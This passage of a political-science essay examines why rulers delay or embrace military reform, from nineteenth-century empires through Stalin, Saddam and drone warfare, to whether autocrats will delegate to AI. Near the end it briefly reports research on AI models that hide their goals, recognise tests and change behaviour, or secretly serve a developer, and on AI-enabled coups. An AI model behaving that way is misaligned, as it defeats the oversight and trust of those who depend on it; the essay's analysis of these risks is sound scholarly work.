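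Money and politics are hard to separate, though, since the Qing court avoided foreign loans it could have had and Nicholas I preferred to spend on soldiers. The theory explains a good deal about what a state can adopt, but it doesn't account for a ruler who can afford an innovation and thinks he would lose his throne by adopting it. It also needs a measure of an organization's flexibility that doesn't depend on whether the organization changed.

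### Weapons in large samples

Six lags from four countries are too few to separate these explanations statistically. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) covers far more cases. It uses about 500 sources to date each independent state's adoption of 29 weapons, from flintlock muskets to armed drones. It measures each lag from the year any state first adopted the weapon, not from a defeat. For example, France adopted recoilless artillery in 1898 and Germany in 1904, so Germany's lag was six years. States at the technological frontier, including Russia, had average lags of five to ten years.

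Hariri and Wingender then compared 1,064 country-weapon pairs, including only countries that eventually adopted the weapon. They estimated how many years sooner a country adopted a weapon if, within ten years of the weapon's first appearance, the country was at war or a neighbour got the weapon. They also looked at wealth, democracy and material capabilities (an index of population, industry and military resources).

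| Circumstance | Years sooner, considered alone | Years sooner, considered together | Years sooner, within the same country |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Neighbour adopts | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Above-median capabilities | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Above-median income | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |

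The estimates in the last column exclude permanent differences between countries, such as Britain always being richer than Bolivia, so they mostly show whether a country moved faster when its own circumstances changed. War and a newly armed neighbour still mattered, but wealth and capabilities no longer did, probably because countries' rankings on them rarely change.

The result for democracy is the most relevant to insulated rulers. Autocracies were not noticeably slower than democracies to acquire weapons once other circumstances are taken into account. Any fears autocrats had about an innovation don't seem to have delayed rifles, tanks and aircraft by more than a year or so on average.

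The effects of war and neighbours are also quite small, speeding up adoption by two or three years, while some lags in the four empires lasted decades. One reason is that the data cover only lethal hardware on land and in the air. They leave out organization, doctrine and training, which were what the Janissaries fought over. An Ottoman sultan who gave new muskets to an undrilled army would count as having adopted them.

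The causes are also in some doubt. A country may be at war because it has just rearmed, and the war variable doesn't record who won, so it can't isolate the effect of defeat. A neighbour's purchase of a weapon might frighten a government into buying it too, or might make the weapon easier to find out about and buy. Hariri and Wingender favour fear, which is plausible, but the regression can't distinguish the two explanations.

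These studies also give some idea of how much refusing to modernize reduces a state's chance of winning a war. In 103 interstate wars between 1816 and 2007, the country that started the war won 89 per cent of the time if it had the more advanced weapons, and 50 per cent if it had the less advanced ones. Part of the gap reflects other strengths, because well-armed states also tend to be richer and larger. When Hariri and Wingender control for material capabilities and regime type, superior arms are still associated with an increase of about 22 percentage points in the chance of winning.

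### Schooling, and dictators with modern weapons

Mass schooling is a better test of deeper reform, because it takes years to produce benefits and teaches people things the ruler may not want them to know. *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) assembles data on European countries over 150 years and on a larger set of countries since the Second World War. Governments invested more in education when they faced military threats. Democracies invested less than autocracies overall, but increased their investment more when threatened.

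Countries with military rivals might differ from others in many ways, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at rivalries elsewhere in a country's neighbourhood, which its own school policy is unlikely to have caused. The patterns held. This makes it more credible that threats lead to schooling, although a dangerous neighbourhood could also affect schools through trade or nationalism.

Together with the weapons data, this suggests that autocrats respond to a threat about as much as elected leaders do when they can meet it with weapons, but less when they have to educate the population. Japan is an obvious exception. In 1872 the Meiji government set out to make eight years of school compulsory, then cut this to three in 1880 because farming families needed their children's labour.

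Rulers who can buy modern weapons may not need the rest of the reforms. In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender report that countries centuries behind western Europe in social and economic development are often only decades behind in weapons. In western Europe, weapons and development advanced together, and governments that needed mass armies had to build bureaucracies and offer their people rights in return for taxes and service. Tanks and aircraft let later rulers fight with fewer soldiers. In data covering 1850 to 2010, countries whose arms were far ahead of their economies had less democracy, more violent repression and more corrupt officials.

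These weapons also helped rulers stay in power. At a given level of income, autocracies with better arms than the median were half as likely as the others to become democracies. Since 1895, the start of a popular resistance movement has raised the chance of democratization a year later by about 15 percentage points in the less well-armed autocracies, while the effect in the better-armed ones has been small and statistically insignificant.

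A country might buy weapons because its government already expects unrest. To deal with this, Hariri and Wingender predicted each country's arsenal from what other countries had, giving nearer countries more weight. This works only if foreign arsenals have no effect on a country's democracy except through its own weapons.

Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis, which covers 169 countries. The main results barely changed when they gave older weapons less weight or dropped countries, decades and regions one at a time. They were less reassured about the prediction from foreign arsenals, because when they shuffled it at random 1,000 times, only one shuffle was as strongly linked to income per head as the real prediction, and none was as strongly linked to trade. Foreign arsenals therefore seem to be related to a country's wealth and trade, which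 could affect democracy directly. They used a simplified version of the shuffling test because the full one would have taken about ten days to run, so the result is a reason to be cautious about the original finding but does not refute it.

### The states that drop out

All of these comparisons have a selection problem. A state that refused to reform and lost its independence has no date of adoption, so it never enters a table of lags. Koyama and colleagues mention Korea, Vietnam and Sulu, a sultanate in what is now the Philippines, as long-established Asian states that fell to colonial powers. In their model, a very small country runs out of money even under a modest threat, whether or not it reforms. Haym and Motin limit their theory to countries large enough to become great powers, which excludes most of the states that disappeared. The weapons data have a similar gap, since states leave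 the sample when they cease to exist and the comparison of lags includes only adopters.

Suppose foreign powers threaten ten states. Four reform after 10 years and two after 50. Conquerors take the other four after 30 years, before they reform. A historian would report the average lag among the six reformers, which is 23 years. But six of the ten states refused for at least 30 years. Counting only the survivors makes refusal look shorter than it was, and safer, because it leaves out the four states that lost their independence by refusing.

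States that refuse to reform are not always conquered. Hariri and Wingender note that some countries, especially small ones, have gone without expensive weapons and relied on allies or on being remote. A larger state can also rely on allies for a while, as the Ottomans did when Russia and later other European powers protected them from Egypt. A study limited to reformers and conquered states would leave out governments that survived because a stronger power found them useful.

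Reform also happened without defeat, as with Nicholas I's railway to Moscow and the shogunate's army reform of 1862. A study that starts from a list of defeats leaves these cases out and makes defeat look more necessary for reform than it was.

A convincing study would start with every state that faced a much stronger foreign power at a given date, whatever happened to it later, and follow each until it reformed, fell or escaped the danger. If a state was conquered before it reformed, the study would count its refusal to reform as lasting at least until the conquest. It would also have to account for the fact that badly run states lose more wars and may reform more slowly for the same reasons. The closest evidence here compares each country with itself over time in the weapons data, but it covers only hardware and doesn't separate defeats from victories.

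### Whether reform saved the ruler

Reform can save a state without saving the person who orders it, and a ruler deciding whether to reform presumably cares about the difference. Five reforms from the four empires had very different outcomes for the people in charge.

| Reform | What happened to the ruler or regime | Years until the dynasty or regime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Ottoman New Order, from 1792 | Rebels deposed Selim III in 1807 | 130 |
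| Ottoman drilled army, 1826 | Mahmud II died on the throne in 1839 | 96 |
| Russian emancipation, 1861 | Revolutionaries killed Alexander II in 1881 | 56 |
| Shogunate's army reform, 1862 | Rival domains overthrew the shogunate | 5 to 6 |
| Qing New Policies, 1901 | Cixi died in power in 1908 | 11 |

Only Mahmud and Cixi clearly died of natural causes while still in power, and Cixi's dynasty outlived her by little more than three years. China, Japan and Russia all remained independent, and a Turkish state replaced the Ottoman Empire in 1922. In these cases reform seems to have helped the countries survive more than it helped their rulers.

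The table can't show what would have happened if these rulers had refused to reform. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Randolph Siverson and Gary Woller, in *War and the Fate of Regimes* (1992), studied wars between states from 1816 to 1975 and found that governments were more likely to fall violently after losing a war than after winning one. A defeated ruler is therefore in danger whatever he does, and some of the reformers would probably have fallen sooner if they had done nothing.

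The sociologist Theda Skocpol argues in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) that the great revolutions in France, Russia and China began when old monarchies couldn't keep up with foreign military competition. In France and China, landed elites had enough political power to obstruct the reforms the monarchy needed. In Russia the tsars could impose reforms, but a backward agricultural economy left the country too weak for the First World War. Skocpol contrasts these cases with Prussia and Japan, where officials reformed from above and no landed class was strong enough to stop them.

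In Skocpol's account, the monarchies fell because reform was too weak or too late. The Tokugawa and the Qing fit this only partly. Chinese elites did obstruct reform for decades, but reform then gave them the means to break away. Earlier reform might have helped the Qing, or it might have given the elites those means sooner. The comparison with Japan doesn't settle this, because Japan's successful reformers had overthrown the old ruler.

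Hariri and Wingender find that advanced weapons made every kind of regime change less likely except military coups. An autocrat with modern weapons could defeat a crowd, but he still depended on officers who knew how to use them, as Abdülhamid II found in 1908 and the Qing court in 1911.

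## Giving up personal control of command, from the Second World War to AI in current wars

An autocrat who lets a general decide when to attack relies on the general's judgement, and may learn too late whether the general was competent or loyal. Handing military decisions to AI carries a similar risk, so rulers who gave up some control of command in wartime are a closer precedent for this than rulers who bought guns.

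Stalin and Saddam Hussein both loosened their personal control of military command after heavy defeats, and both later took much of it back. In more recent wars, armies have let software steer drones and recognize targets. Most accounts from 2025 and 2026 still describe people deciding where to attack and whether to widen a war.

### Why rulers weaken their own armies

Coup-proofing, as Abdülhamid II practised it, made an army safer for the ruler and worse at fighting. In *The Dictator's Army*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2015) explains why some dictators accept a weaker army and others don't. According to Talmadge, a ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal men over capable ones, limits training, makes the decisions himself and discourages officers from talking to one another. These practices make a plot harder to organize, but they also make it harder for tanks, infantry and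 aircraft to work together in war.

Talmadge argues that a ruler imposes these controls when he worries most about threats at home, and relaxes them when he worries more about a foreign army. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011), the thesis that preceded the book, compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq. None of the four was a democracy, and political leaders interfered heavily in all four armies. South Vietnam's leaders imposed damaging controls on most of their army but largely spared its 1st Division, which fought about as well as the North Vietnamese. The division shared a government, a culture and an American sponsor with the rest of the army, so the comparison is good evidence that the controls themselves did harm.

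A ruler can relax these controls without surrendering political power. Talmadge points out that North Vietnam's leaders interfered in their army as much as South Vietnam's leaders did in theirs, but in ways that helped it fight. A ruler can let commanders run a battle while still setting the war's aims and dismissing anyone he distrusts.

The theory's weak point is that it takes the ruler's perception of danger as given. When a dictator loosens control, a historian can always say that the dictator must have come to fear foreigners more than his own officers. Acemoglu and Robinson's model has the same weakness.

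Statistical work suggests that fear of a coup affects how rulers use their troops. Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to face civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but no more likely when it was low. Powell's explanation is that these regimes often have well-armed special units, but a ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send them away to fight.

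### Stalin and the commissars

Soviet commissars were Communist Party representatives attached to military units. Time's 1942 report *No More Commissars* says they checked officers' loyalty, lectured the troops and helped make tactical decisions. The system dated from the civil war after 1917, when the Red Army needed former tsarist officers but didn't trust them.

The government had already tried to do without commissars after the army's poor showing against Finland. In August 1940, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's decree *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) gave commanders full authority over their units. Germany invaded in June 1941, and within a month the Presidium's decree *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) brought the commissars back. They now shared full responsibility with the commander and were to exercise "rigid control" over how units carried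 out orders. Stalin made himself supreme commander and had the general commanding the front west of Moscow shot, along with his staff.

The worst defeats of the war therefore led at first to tighter control. By December 1941 the Germans claimed to have taken three million prisoners, so Stalin can't have delayed delegating because the foreign threat was too small. Talmadge's argument still holds if the collapse made Stalin fear disloyalty as much as it made him fear the Germans. But then defeat can lead a ruler either to tighten control or to delegate, and the theory has to explain when each happens.

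Stalin loosened control in the second year of the war with Germany, after failures that were more clearly his fault, because the offensives of early 1942 had been his idea. In May the Germans trapped about 240,000 Soviet troops near Kharkov, and by September they were fighting for Stalingrad. The Germans had occupied territory where 80 million people, almost 40 per cent of the Soviet population, had lived.

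*The Change Of Seasons*, a chapter in a US Army history by Earl Ziemke and Magna Bauer, describes how Stalin gave up some of his personal control of command. In August 1942 he made Georgy Zhukov deputy supreme commander. Zhukov and Aleksandr Vasilevsky, the chief of the General Staff, became his main advisers, and he consulted them on decisions he had often made alone. They could also give orders directly to commanders in the field. Both men signed the plan for a counteroffensive at Stalingrad, and Stalin endorsed it.

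He also gave ordinary commanders more authority. On 9 October 1942, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's decree *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) made them solely responsible for their units. *The Change Of Seasons* says that the decree didn't blame the commissars for any harm, but only found them unnecessary. The decree's full text goes a little further, saying that they could become "a drag on the improvement of the administration of troops".

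The political deputies who replaced the commissars could not overrule a commander, but they could report on him through a separate channel. The number of party members on military duty rose from 654,000 at the start of 1941 to 1.9 million two years later. Stalin let officers make more decisions, but the party watched them at least as closely as before.

Stalin also expected his generals to use their new authority. General Konstantin Rokossovsky recalled hearing a dismissed front commander complain to Stalin that a representative from supreme headquarters had kept overriding him. Stalin asked whether he had a telephone, then told him he had been dismissed for not using it to complain. The generals had seen colleagues shot the year before, and some probably wondered whether it was safe to complain.

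The counteroffensive began on 19 November and surrounded the German Sixth Army within days. It was much better prepared than the attack of early September, when Stalin demanded immediate action and the Red Army sent in three reserve armies of untrained men. Stalin's handing the planning to Zhukov and Vasilevsky very likely helped.

But the Soviet Union also had far more tanks and men. Its factories built 24,446 tanks in 1942, more than three times as many as in 1941, and it had 6.5 million men in the field against about four million for Germany and its allies. The decree abolishing the commissars had been in force for only six weeks. German intelligence had already concluded in August that senior Soviet commanders were mastering modern tactics, so a good deal of the improvement came before the decree.

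After the war, Stalin moved against the officers who had won it. Time later reported that he banished Zhukov to Odessa and the Urals to keep the army from threatening the regime. In July 1946, the Otago Daily Times' *Red Army Command* repeated a rumour that Zhukov had brought favourite staff officers back from Germany, who had formed a faction inside the Kremlin. Time's *Dragoon's Day* describes an organization of political deputies that had grown huge and frightening again. These are foreign press accounts of a secretive government, so the details are uncertain, but Zhukov did not hold another top command while Stalin lived.

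### Saddam Hussein's two armies

Saddam had failed the entrance exam for Baghdad's military academy, and his party had come to power in a coup. One of his generals later recalled him comparing the army to a pet tiger. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies Talmadge's framework to Iraq in 1980, which had serious internal security problems but few serious foreign threats. That September, Saddam invaded Iran with an army he had organized to prevent a coup.

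The records and interviews in Talmadge's thesis show how these arrangements affected Iraqi forces in battle. Commanders referred decisions up the chain to Saddam's small staff in Baghdad, which couldn't handle them all. Saddam moved officers around so they could not build a following. Intelligence officers eavesdropped on Iraq's own corps, and commanders hid their losses because they feared execution, even when this meant getting no reinforcements. Saddam also discouraged contact between the army and the air force. In 1984 Iraqi aircraft did nothing to stop the Iranians from building a 17-kilometre floating bridge through the marshes.

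Iran had retaken most of its lost territory by mid-1982 and then invaded Iraq. In response, Saddam promoted some officers who had fought well, including men outside his party, and reportedly executed as many as 300 senior officers for poor performance. He changed little about training or command. In 1984 a general still felt the need to explain in an Iraqi military journal why training mattered.

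Two defeats in 1986 led to bigger changes. In February Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's only outlet to the Gulf. The defenders were mostly party militia, and many fled within two days. Their commanders seem to have delayed reporting the collapse because they feared punishment. Iraq then tried for weeks to retake the peninsula but failed, even with chemical weapons.

In May Saddam had four divisions seize the Iranian border town of Mehran, hoping to exchange it for Faw. The general in charge wanted to take the heights above the town, but Saddam refused because that would have required elite troops who were guarding Baghdad. Iran took the heights and attacked. The general had to request air support through Baghdad, and the approval arrived after his men had retreated. The general is believed to have been executed. Saddam's refusal to release the elite troops fits Powell's explanation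 almost exactly.

Iraqi generals blamed Saddam's interference for both defeats. After meeting with them in July 1986 and March 1987, Saddam gave them much more freedom, but mainly in the Republican Guard, which had begun as his palace guard.

| | Before 1986 | Republican Guard from 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Mostly loyalty and family ties | Mostly performance in battle |
| Training | Short and restricted | Months of exercises, some on full-size copies of Iranian positions |
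| Command | Decisions made in Baghdad | Field commanders ran operations |
| Information | Officers discouraged from communicating | Army and air force allowed to co-operate |

He recalled many political officers and expanded the Guard to more than two dozen brigades. A US military assessment concluded that the generals' plan left him little more than an observer, because nobody could run a campaign of several weeks from the palace.

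Saddam delegated to the part of the army he needed most, but he built another force to guard against it. He formed this Special Republican Guard from the Republican Guard's original members to protect him in Baghdad. He also kept stricter controls over most of the regular army and tightened his hold on the civilian government.

In 1988 Iraq won five battles in quick succession and recovered nearly all the territory it had lost. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes the improvement to changes in how Saddam saw the threats he faced. The contrast between the Republican Guard and the rest of the army supports the idea that his new policies helped. However, the Guard also got the best officers and equipment, and Iran was exhausted, having lost perhaps 50,000 men in the offensives of the previous winter and spring. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA, 2015)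 is more sceptical about how much anyone learned. It finds that military professionalism was rarely evident, and that until the end of the war both Saddam and Iran's leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, partly judged effectiveness by their own side's casualties.

Saddam may also have given way because his generals had the power to insist. In April 1986 a Hungarian diplomat in Baghdad reported that the army would not accept the blame for Faw, and that officers were openly mentioning the president's part in it. If so, he loosened control because refusing had become dangerous at home. Talmadge's theory predicts the same decision, since losing the war and angering the generals were by then much the same problem.

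Iran's leaders drew a different lesson from the same war. General Ali Sayyad Shirazi, a professional officer trained under the old monarchy, had planned the capture of Faw. Khomeini removed him in August 1986 and gave the Revolutionary Guards, a rival force loyal to the revolution, more control over strategy. This suggests that success can persuade a government that it doesn't need professional officers.

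When the war ended, Saddam dismissed much of the Guard's leadership. Talmadge finds that the Iraqi army was ineffective again by 1991, when an American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait.

Stalin abolished the commissars about 16 months after Germany invaded and five months after the defeat at Kharkov. Saddam began his main changes four years after Iran invaded Iraq and five months after Iran took Faw. These lags are shorter than those of most nineteenth-century reforms. This may be because a ruler can change who gives orders, or reverse that change, in a day, while a railway takes years to build.

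### Drones in Russia and Ukraine

Drone software can navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals, or keep a drone pointed at a tank the pilot has already chosen. Both jobs replace a pilot's flying skill. Software that chooses the tank replaces some of the pilot's judgement. Generals and rulers decide where an army should attack, or whether to strike a country that has stayed out of the war.

Ukraine and Russia have both automated some drone flying. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The gain came largely from removing the radio link that Russian jammers attack. She found that people still made the decision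 to strike.

Russia may have let drones choose their own targets, a decision that Ukraine, in Bondar's account, kept for people. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. But the claim comes from an enemy that examined the equipment, and what the drone can do doesn't show how often Russian units let it select targets.

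Both armies also avoid jamming without autonomy by flying some drones on fibre-optic cables several kilometres long, which carry the pilot's commands without a radio signal. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but a person stays in control until impact. Enemy jamming creates demand for drones that resist it, which engineers can meet with or without AI.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 shows that a leader can delegate the steering of weapons and still decide whether to risk escalation. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia on lorries and launched them near the airfields. Pilots flew them remotely, and according to the service, software could finish a planned route if the signal failed. President Volodymyr Zelensky had overseen the preparations for a year and a half. Hitting aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons risked a severe response,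 and Zelensky kept the decision to take that risk.

Comparing Ukraine and Russia gives a rough test of whether regime type or danger matters more. Ukraine has suspended elections under martial law, but its government still answers to the public to some degree. In July 2025, street protests made it reverse a law weakening two anti-corruption agencies. Russia's government faces much less public pressure, yet the two armies automated similar parts of a drone's flight at about the same time. This fits Hariri and Wingender's finding that autocracies and democracies acquire weapons at similar speeds.

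Comparing Russia and Ukraine is a weak test of whether autocracies delegate less to AI, because the two armies are fighting the same war and take apart each other's drones. Danger doesn't explain how much each army delegated very well either. If it were the main cause, Ukraine should have delegated more than Russia, because it is fighting for its existence and is shorter of soldiers. The accounts from 2025 suggest that jamming, which affects both sides, had more influence on what they automated.

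Governments in danger haven't reliably loosened their command over people, either. In May 2025 a Ukrainian battalion commander, Oleksandr Shyrshyn, publicly asked to leave his post over orders he considered senseless. In Russia, General Ivan Popov lost command of an army in 2023 after complaining about conditions at the front, and a court later imprisoned him for fraud, which he denied. Either government can use a drone that steers itself without having to tolerate an officer who disagrees.

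### Iran, China and decisions at the top

In June 2025 Israel killed the chief of Iran's armed forces and the head of the Revolutionary Guards on the first day of a twelve-day war. The New York Times reported that Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, named replacements down the chain of command in case more commanders died. In August Iran set up a defence council, headed by the president, to review military plans. These measures reassigned decisions among people rather than delegating them to software.

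A government that fears losing its leaders in a single night has a reason to arrange for decisions to be made without them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to allow nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. They suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. By most accounts, though, even the Soviet system relied on officers in a bunker to approve the launch.

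Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge of launch decisions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. Outsiders also have few ways to check whether a government has kept its word.

China has not fought a large war since 1979, so its officers learn mostly from other countries' wars. They were alarmed in 1991 when Iraq's army, which had plenty of Soviet-style equipment, lost to American precision weapons and communications. In 1993 China adopted a new military strategy based on high-technology warfare. Talmadge's work suggests that Iraq's defeat also showed how Saddam's political controls had weakened his army, which is a less welcome lesson for a party that insists on commanding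 the army itself.

Chinese military writers now expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps to plan and direct operations as well as guide weapons. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers said it could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. A commander would still choose the plan, but he could hardly check 10,000 scenarios, so his choice might depend heavily on how the software ranked them.

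Xi was removing senior generals at the same time. That October the party expelled nine of them, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. A ruler who distrusts his generals might welcome planning software that has no ambitions of its own. This motive is speculative, and China's interest in military AI began well before these dismissals. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

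A ruler who used software to plan would still have Saddam's problem with false reports. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) study domestic surveillance, mainly in China, and find that local officials distort the data they send upwards to look competent or vigilant. A planning system that learned from reports like those of Iraqi officers at Faw would have recommended holding positions the army had already lost.

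### Approval without much control

A government can keep a person formally in charge and still delegate most of the decision. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the trade-off for a police force. Mistakes spread quickly if software acts alone, but if officials have to check every alert, the alerts pile up and the speed advantage disappears.

In their example of a rare threat, one person in 10,000 is a real danger and the software is right 99 per cent of the time. In a population of a million, it would flag about 99 of the 100 dangerous people and almost 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in a hundred would be correct. Enemy vehicles near a front line are much less rare, so checking alerts there is easier. An army looking for a few fighters in a crowded city has a problem closer to that of the police.

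Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare six AI systems used in countries including the United States, Russia and China. They find that users in both democracies and autocracies often fail to follow the rules on human oversight. One of the six is Lavender, which Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In 2024, intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving each target. The Israeli military said that the system did not choose targets and that analysts examined them independently. If the officers' account is right, people in a state with competitive elections handed Lavender much of the work of choosing whom to kill, though they formally kept the decision.

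Wars that are not between great powers might lead governments to delegate more to AI. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) hypothesize that shortages and time pressure could lead armies to deploy AI systems before anyone has made them safe. They also suggest that a long war could weaken a state's institutions until it uses AI in place of missing staff for intelligence, co-ordination and decisions. Early deployment and many interacting systems might then make failures harder to notice and stop.

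Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and don't estimate the risk. They acknowledge that armies may prefer predictable systems, and that AI could support human decisions instead of replacing them. The cases of Stalin and Saddam only partly support the hypothesis. Both delegated under pressure, but to officers they could question, watch and dismiss. Stalin's first response to the invasion was also to delegate less.

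The hypothesis also depends on the countries at war having access to highly capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and that AI tested in battle is spreading. They expect arms races and models that anyone can download to widen access, but do not forecast when.

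## What the historical cases imply about delegating to AI

Rulers in danger have given some of their decisions to generals, and armies have recently given some of a drone pilot's work to software. The claim that autocrats will end up delegating the business of government to AI goes much further. It depends on five premises:

1. Insulated rulers resist technologies that threaten their hold on power.
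2. Defeat, or the threat of it, ends their resistance.
3. States that delegate decisions to AI will gain a military advantage comparable to the one that rifles, railways and drilled armies gave.
4. Rulers will find the resulting threat credible.
5. A state can't use AI competitively without handing authority to it.

The four empires provide evidence about resistance and defeat, but almost none about what AI will do for an army. If rulers turn out to welcome AI, the conclusion still holds, because they will delegate sooner and without any defeat. But the argument fails if delegation brings little military advantage, or if a state can get that advantage while people keep making the decisions.

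### AI in place of disloyal subordinates

Rulers in the four empires mostly resisted changes that strengthened other people, but were fairly willing to accept changes that increased their own power. The shoguns kept their own arsenals supplied while limiting what the lords could buy. Mahmud II wanted a drilled army that the Janissaries could not overthrow. Whether an autocrat resists AI probably depends on whom he expects it to strengthen.

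An autocrat may well expect delegating to AI to strengthen him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to co-operate. AI systems good enough to replace these people could be loyal to one person. Forethought expects that some leaders will automate parts of government for this reason, and that a head of state might press for military AI that puts his commands first. An insulated ruler has less to worry about from courts and newspapers, which might object in a democracy.

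In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, such a technology would add to the ruler's advantage at home instead of eroding it, so he would adopt it even without a foreign enemy. He would also be delegating, because the machine would take over decisions that soldiers now make, such as whether to fire on a crowd. Replacing soldiers is some way off, since it takes capable robots as well as capable software. Censors and tax inspectors would be easier to replace.

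But AI can be disloyal too. Forethought warns that a developer, an official or a foreign government could build systems that secretly serve them, and notes that researchers have already demonstrated models that hide their goals until they can act on them. A ruler might not discover this by testing. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour.

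Using the same AI model across an army increases the danger. Suppose an army has 100 units, a coup needs ten of them, and each commander independently has a 1 per cent chance of joining. The chance that ten or more join is less than one in ten million. If one model runs all 100 units and has a 1 per cent chance of secretly serving someone else, the ruler has a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole army. Real officers influence one another, as they did in Macedonia in 1908, so the true difference is smaller. But officers have to recruit each other, which gives informers a chance to catch them.

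A ruler could buy AI from several suppliers and use one system to watch another, much as Saddam built a second guard to watch the first. Forethought recommends that democracies use several suppliers for military AI, for a similar reason. Like coup-proofing usually does, this would probably weaken the army.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Veitch, a legal scholar in Hong Kong, argues that governments are building autonomous AI into their basic functions and will lose control of the processes it manages. Choosing suppliers carefully would not remove this danger. Veitch considers authoritarian states "just as vulnerable", comparing AI to pollution, which even the most autocratic government can't stop from blowing across its borders. The comparison works better for AI used by companies and citizens than for AI in a ministry, which an autocrat can decline to install.

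Other people's use of AI could still be a serious problem for an autocrat. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects advanced AI to help individuals and small groups run influence campaigns that spread distrust and make it harder for governments to act. An autocrat who feared this might restrict AI, or use more of it to find the people responsible.

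Autocrats have reasons both to welcome AI and to fear it, and which are stronger probably depends on the government job being delegated. A ruler would take a much bigger risk by replacing his bodyguard with software than by replacing his tax inspectors, because software that inspects taxes might cheat him but could hardly depose him.

### Defeat, sabotage and agreements

When rulers in the four empires resisted, defeat or threat usually ended the resistance within a few years to half a century. But defeat or threat did not always change the ruler's mind. Some rulers fell and their successors reformed, and Stalin first responded to the German invasion by tightening control. This is only a partial objection, because AI takes over human officials' decisions whether the old ruler or a successor gives in.

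A better objection is that a modern ruler can try to stop his rivals from getting ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state threatened by another's AI project could sabotage it, with anything from a cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. They think the fear of sabotage could deter every major power from trying to dominate the others. If that worked, an autocrat could keep people in charge by holding his rivals back. Rendall and colleagues are doubtful. They find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. A small autocracy would be even less able to stop either of them.

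Governments could also agree to limit delegation. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in the same volume as Fearon that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI, so the two might agree to keep human oversight. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has, because advanced chips come from few factories and large data centres are easy to see. But they can't easily tell whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work, and it would be harder still to tell whether a general had thought about an AI's recommendation before approving it. Brundage is somewhat hopeful that special hardware could verify how countries use their chips. Until such verification exists, a ruler who kept the agreement would have to trust that his rivals were keeping it too.

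### How much delegation would help an army

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations. They interviewed senior national security leaders but work for OpenAI, which has an interest in governments believing this. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an army without AI would be outmatched, which would force governments to rely on automated defence. These are forecasts, mostly about having AI. A state could use AI for advice while its officers kept making the decisions.

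The main advantage of letting AI decide is speed. Suppose officers take 30 minutes over a decision and software takes one. If a missile will arrive in five minutes, only the software can decide in time. If the decision is to move a division, which takes three days, delegating it saves less than 1 per cent of the total time. The savings could still add up if each decision in a campaign depends on the one before, because a chain of 100 would take officers 50 hours and software less than two.

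This suggests that the pressure to delegate will be strongest in air defence, cyber defence and fighting between drones, and fairly strong in the detailed running of a campaign. It should be weak for decisions such as whether to go to war or whom to make defence minister, where a few hours rarely matter.

Delegation also has military drawbacks. Rendall and colleagues note that a clever enemy can manipulate even the leading AI systems, so an army that acted on their decisions without checking them might be easy to trick. Fearon points out that some things are unpredictable however good the software is. If a general chooses between two lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, the enemy's AI can't reliably predict the choice before the order goes out.

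In past wars, better weapons raised a state's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. Delegating to AI could plausibly have an effect of that size where speed decides the fighting. Current wars are a poor test of this because both sides tend to automate the same things at about the same time.

### Nuclear weapons and threats short of invasion

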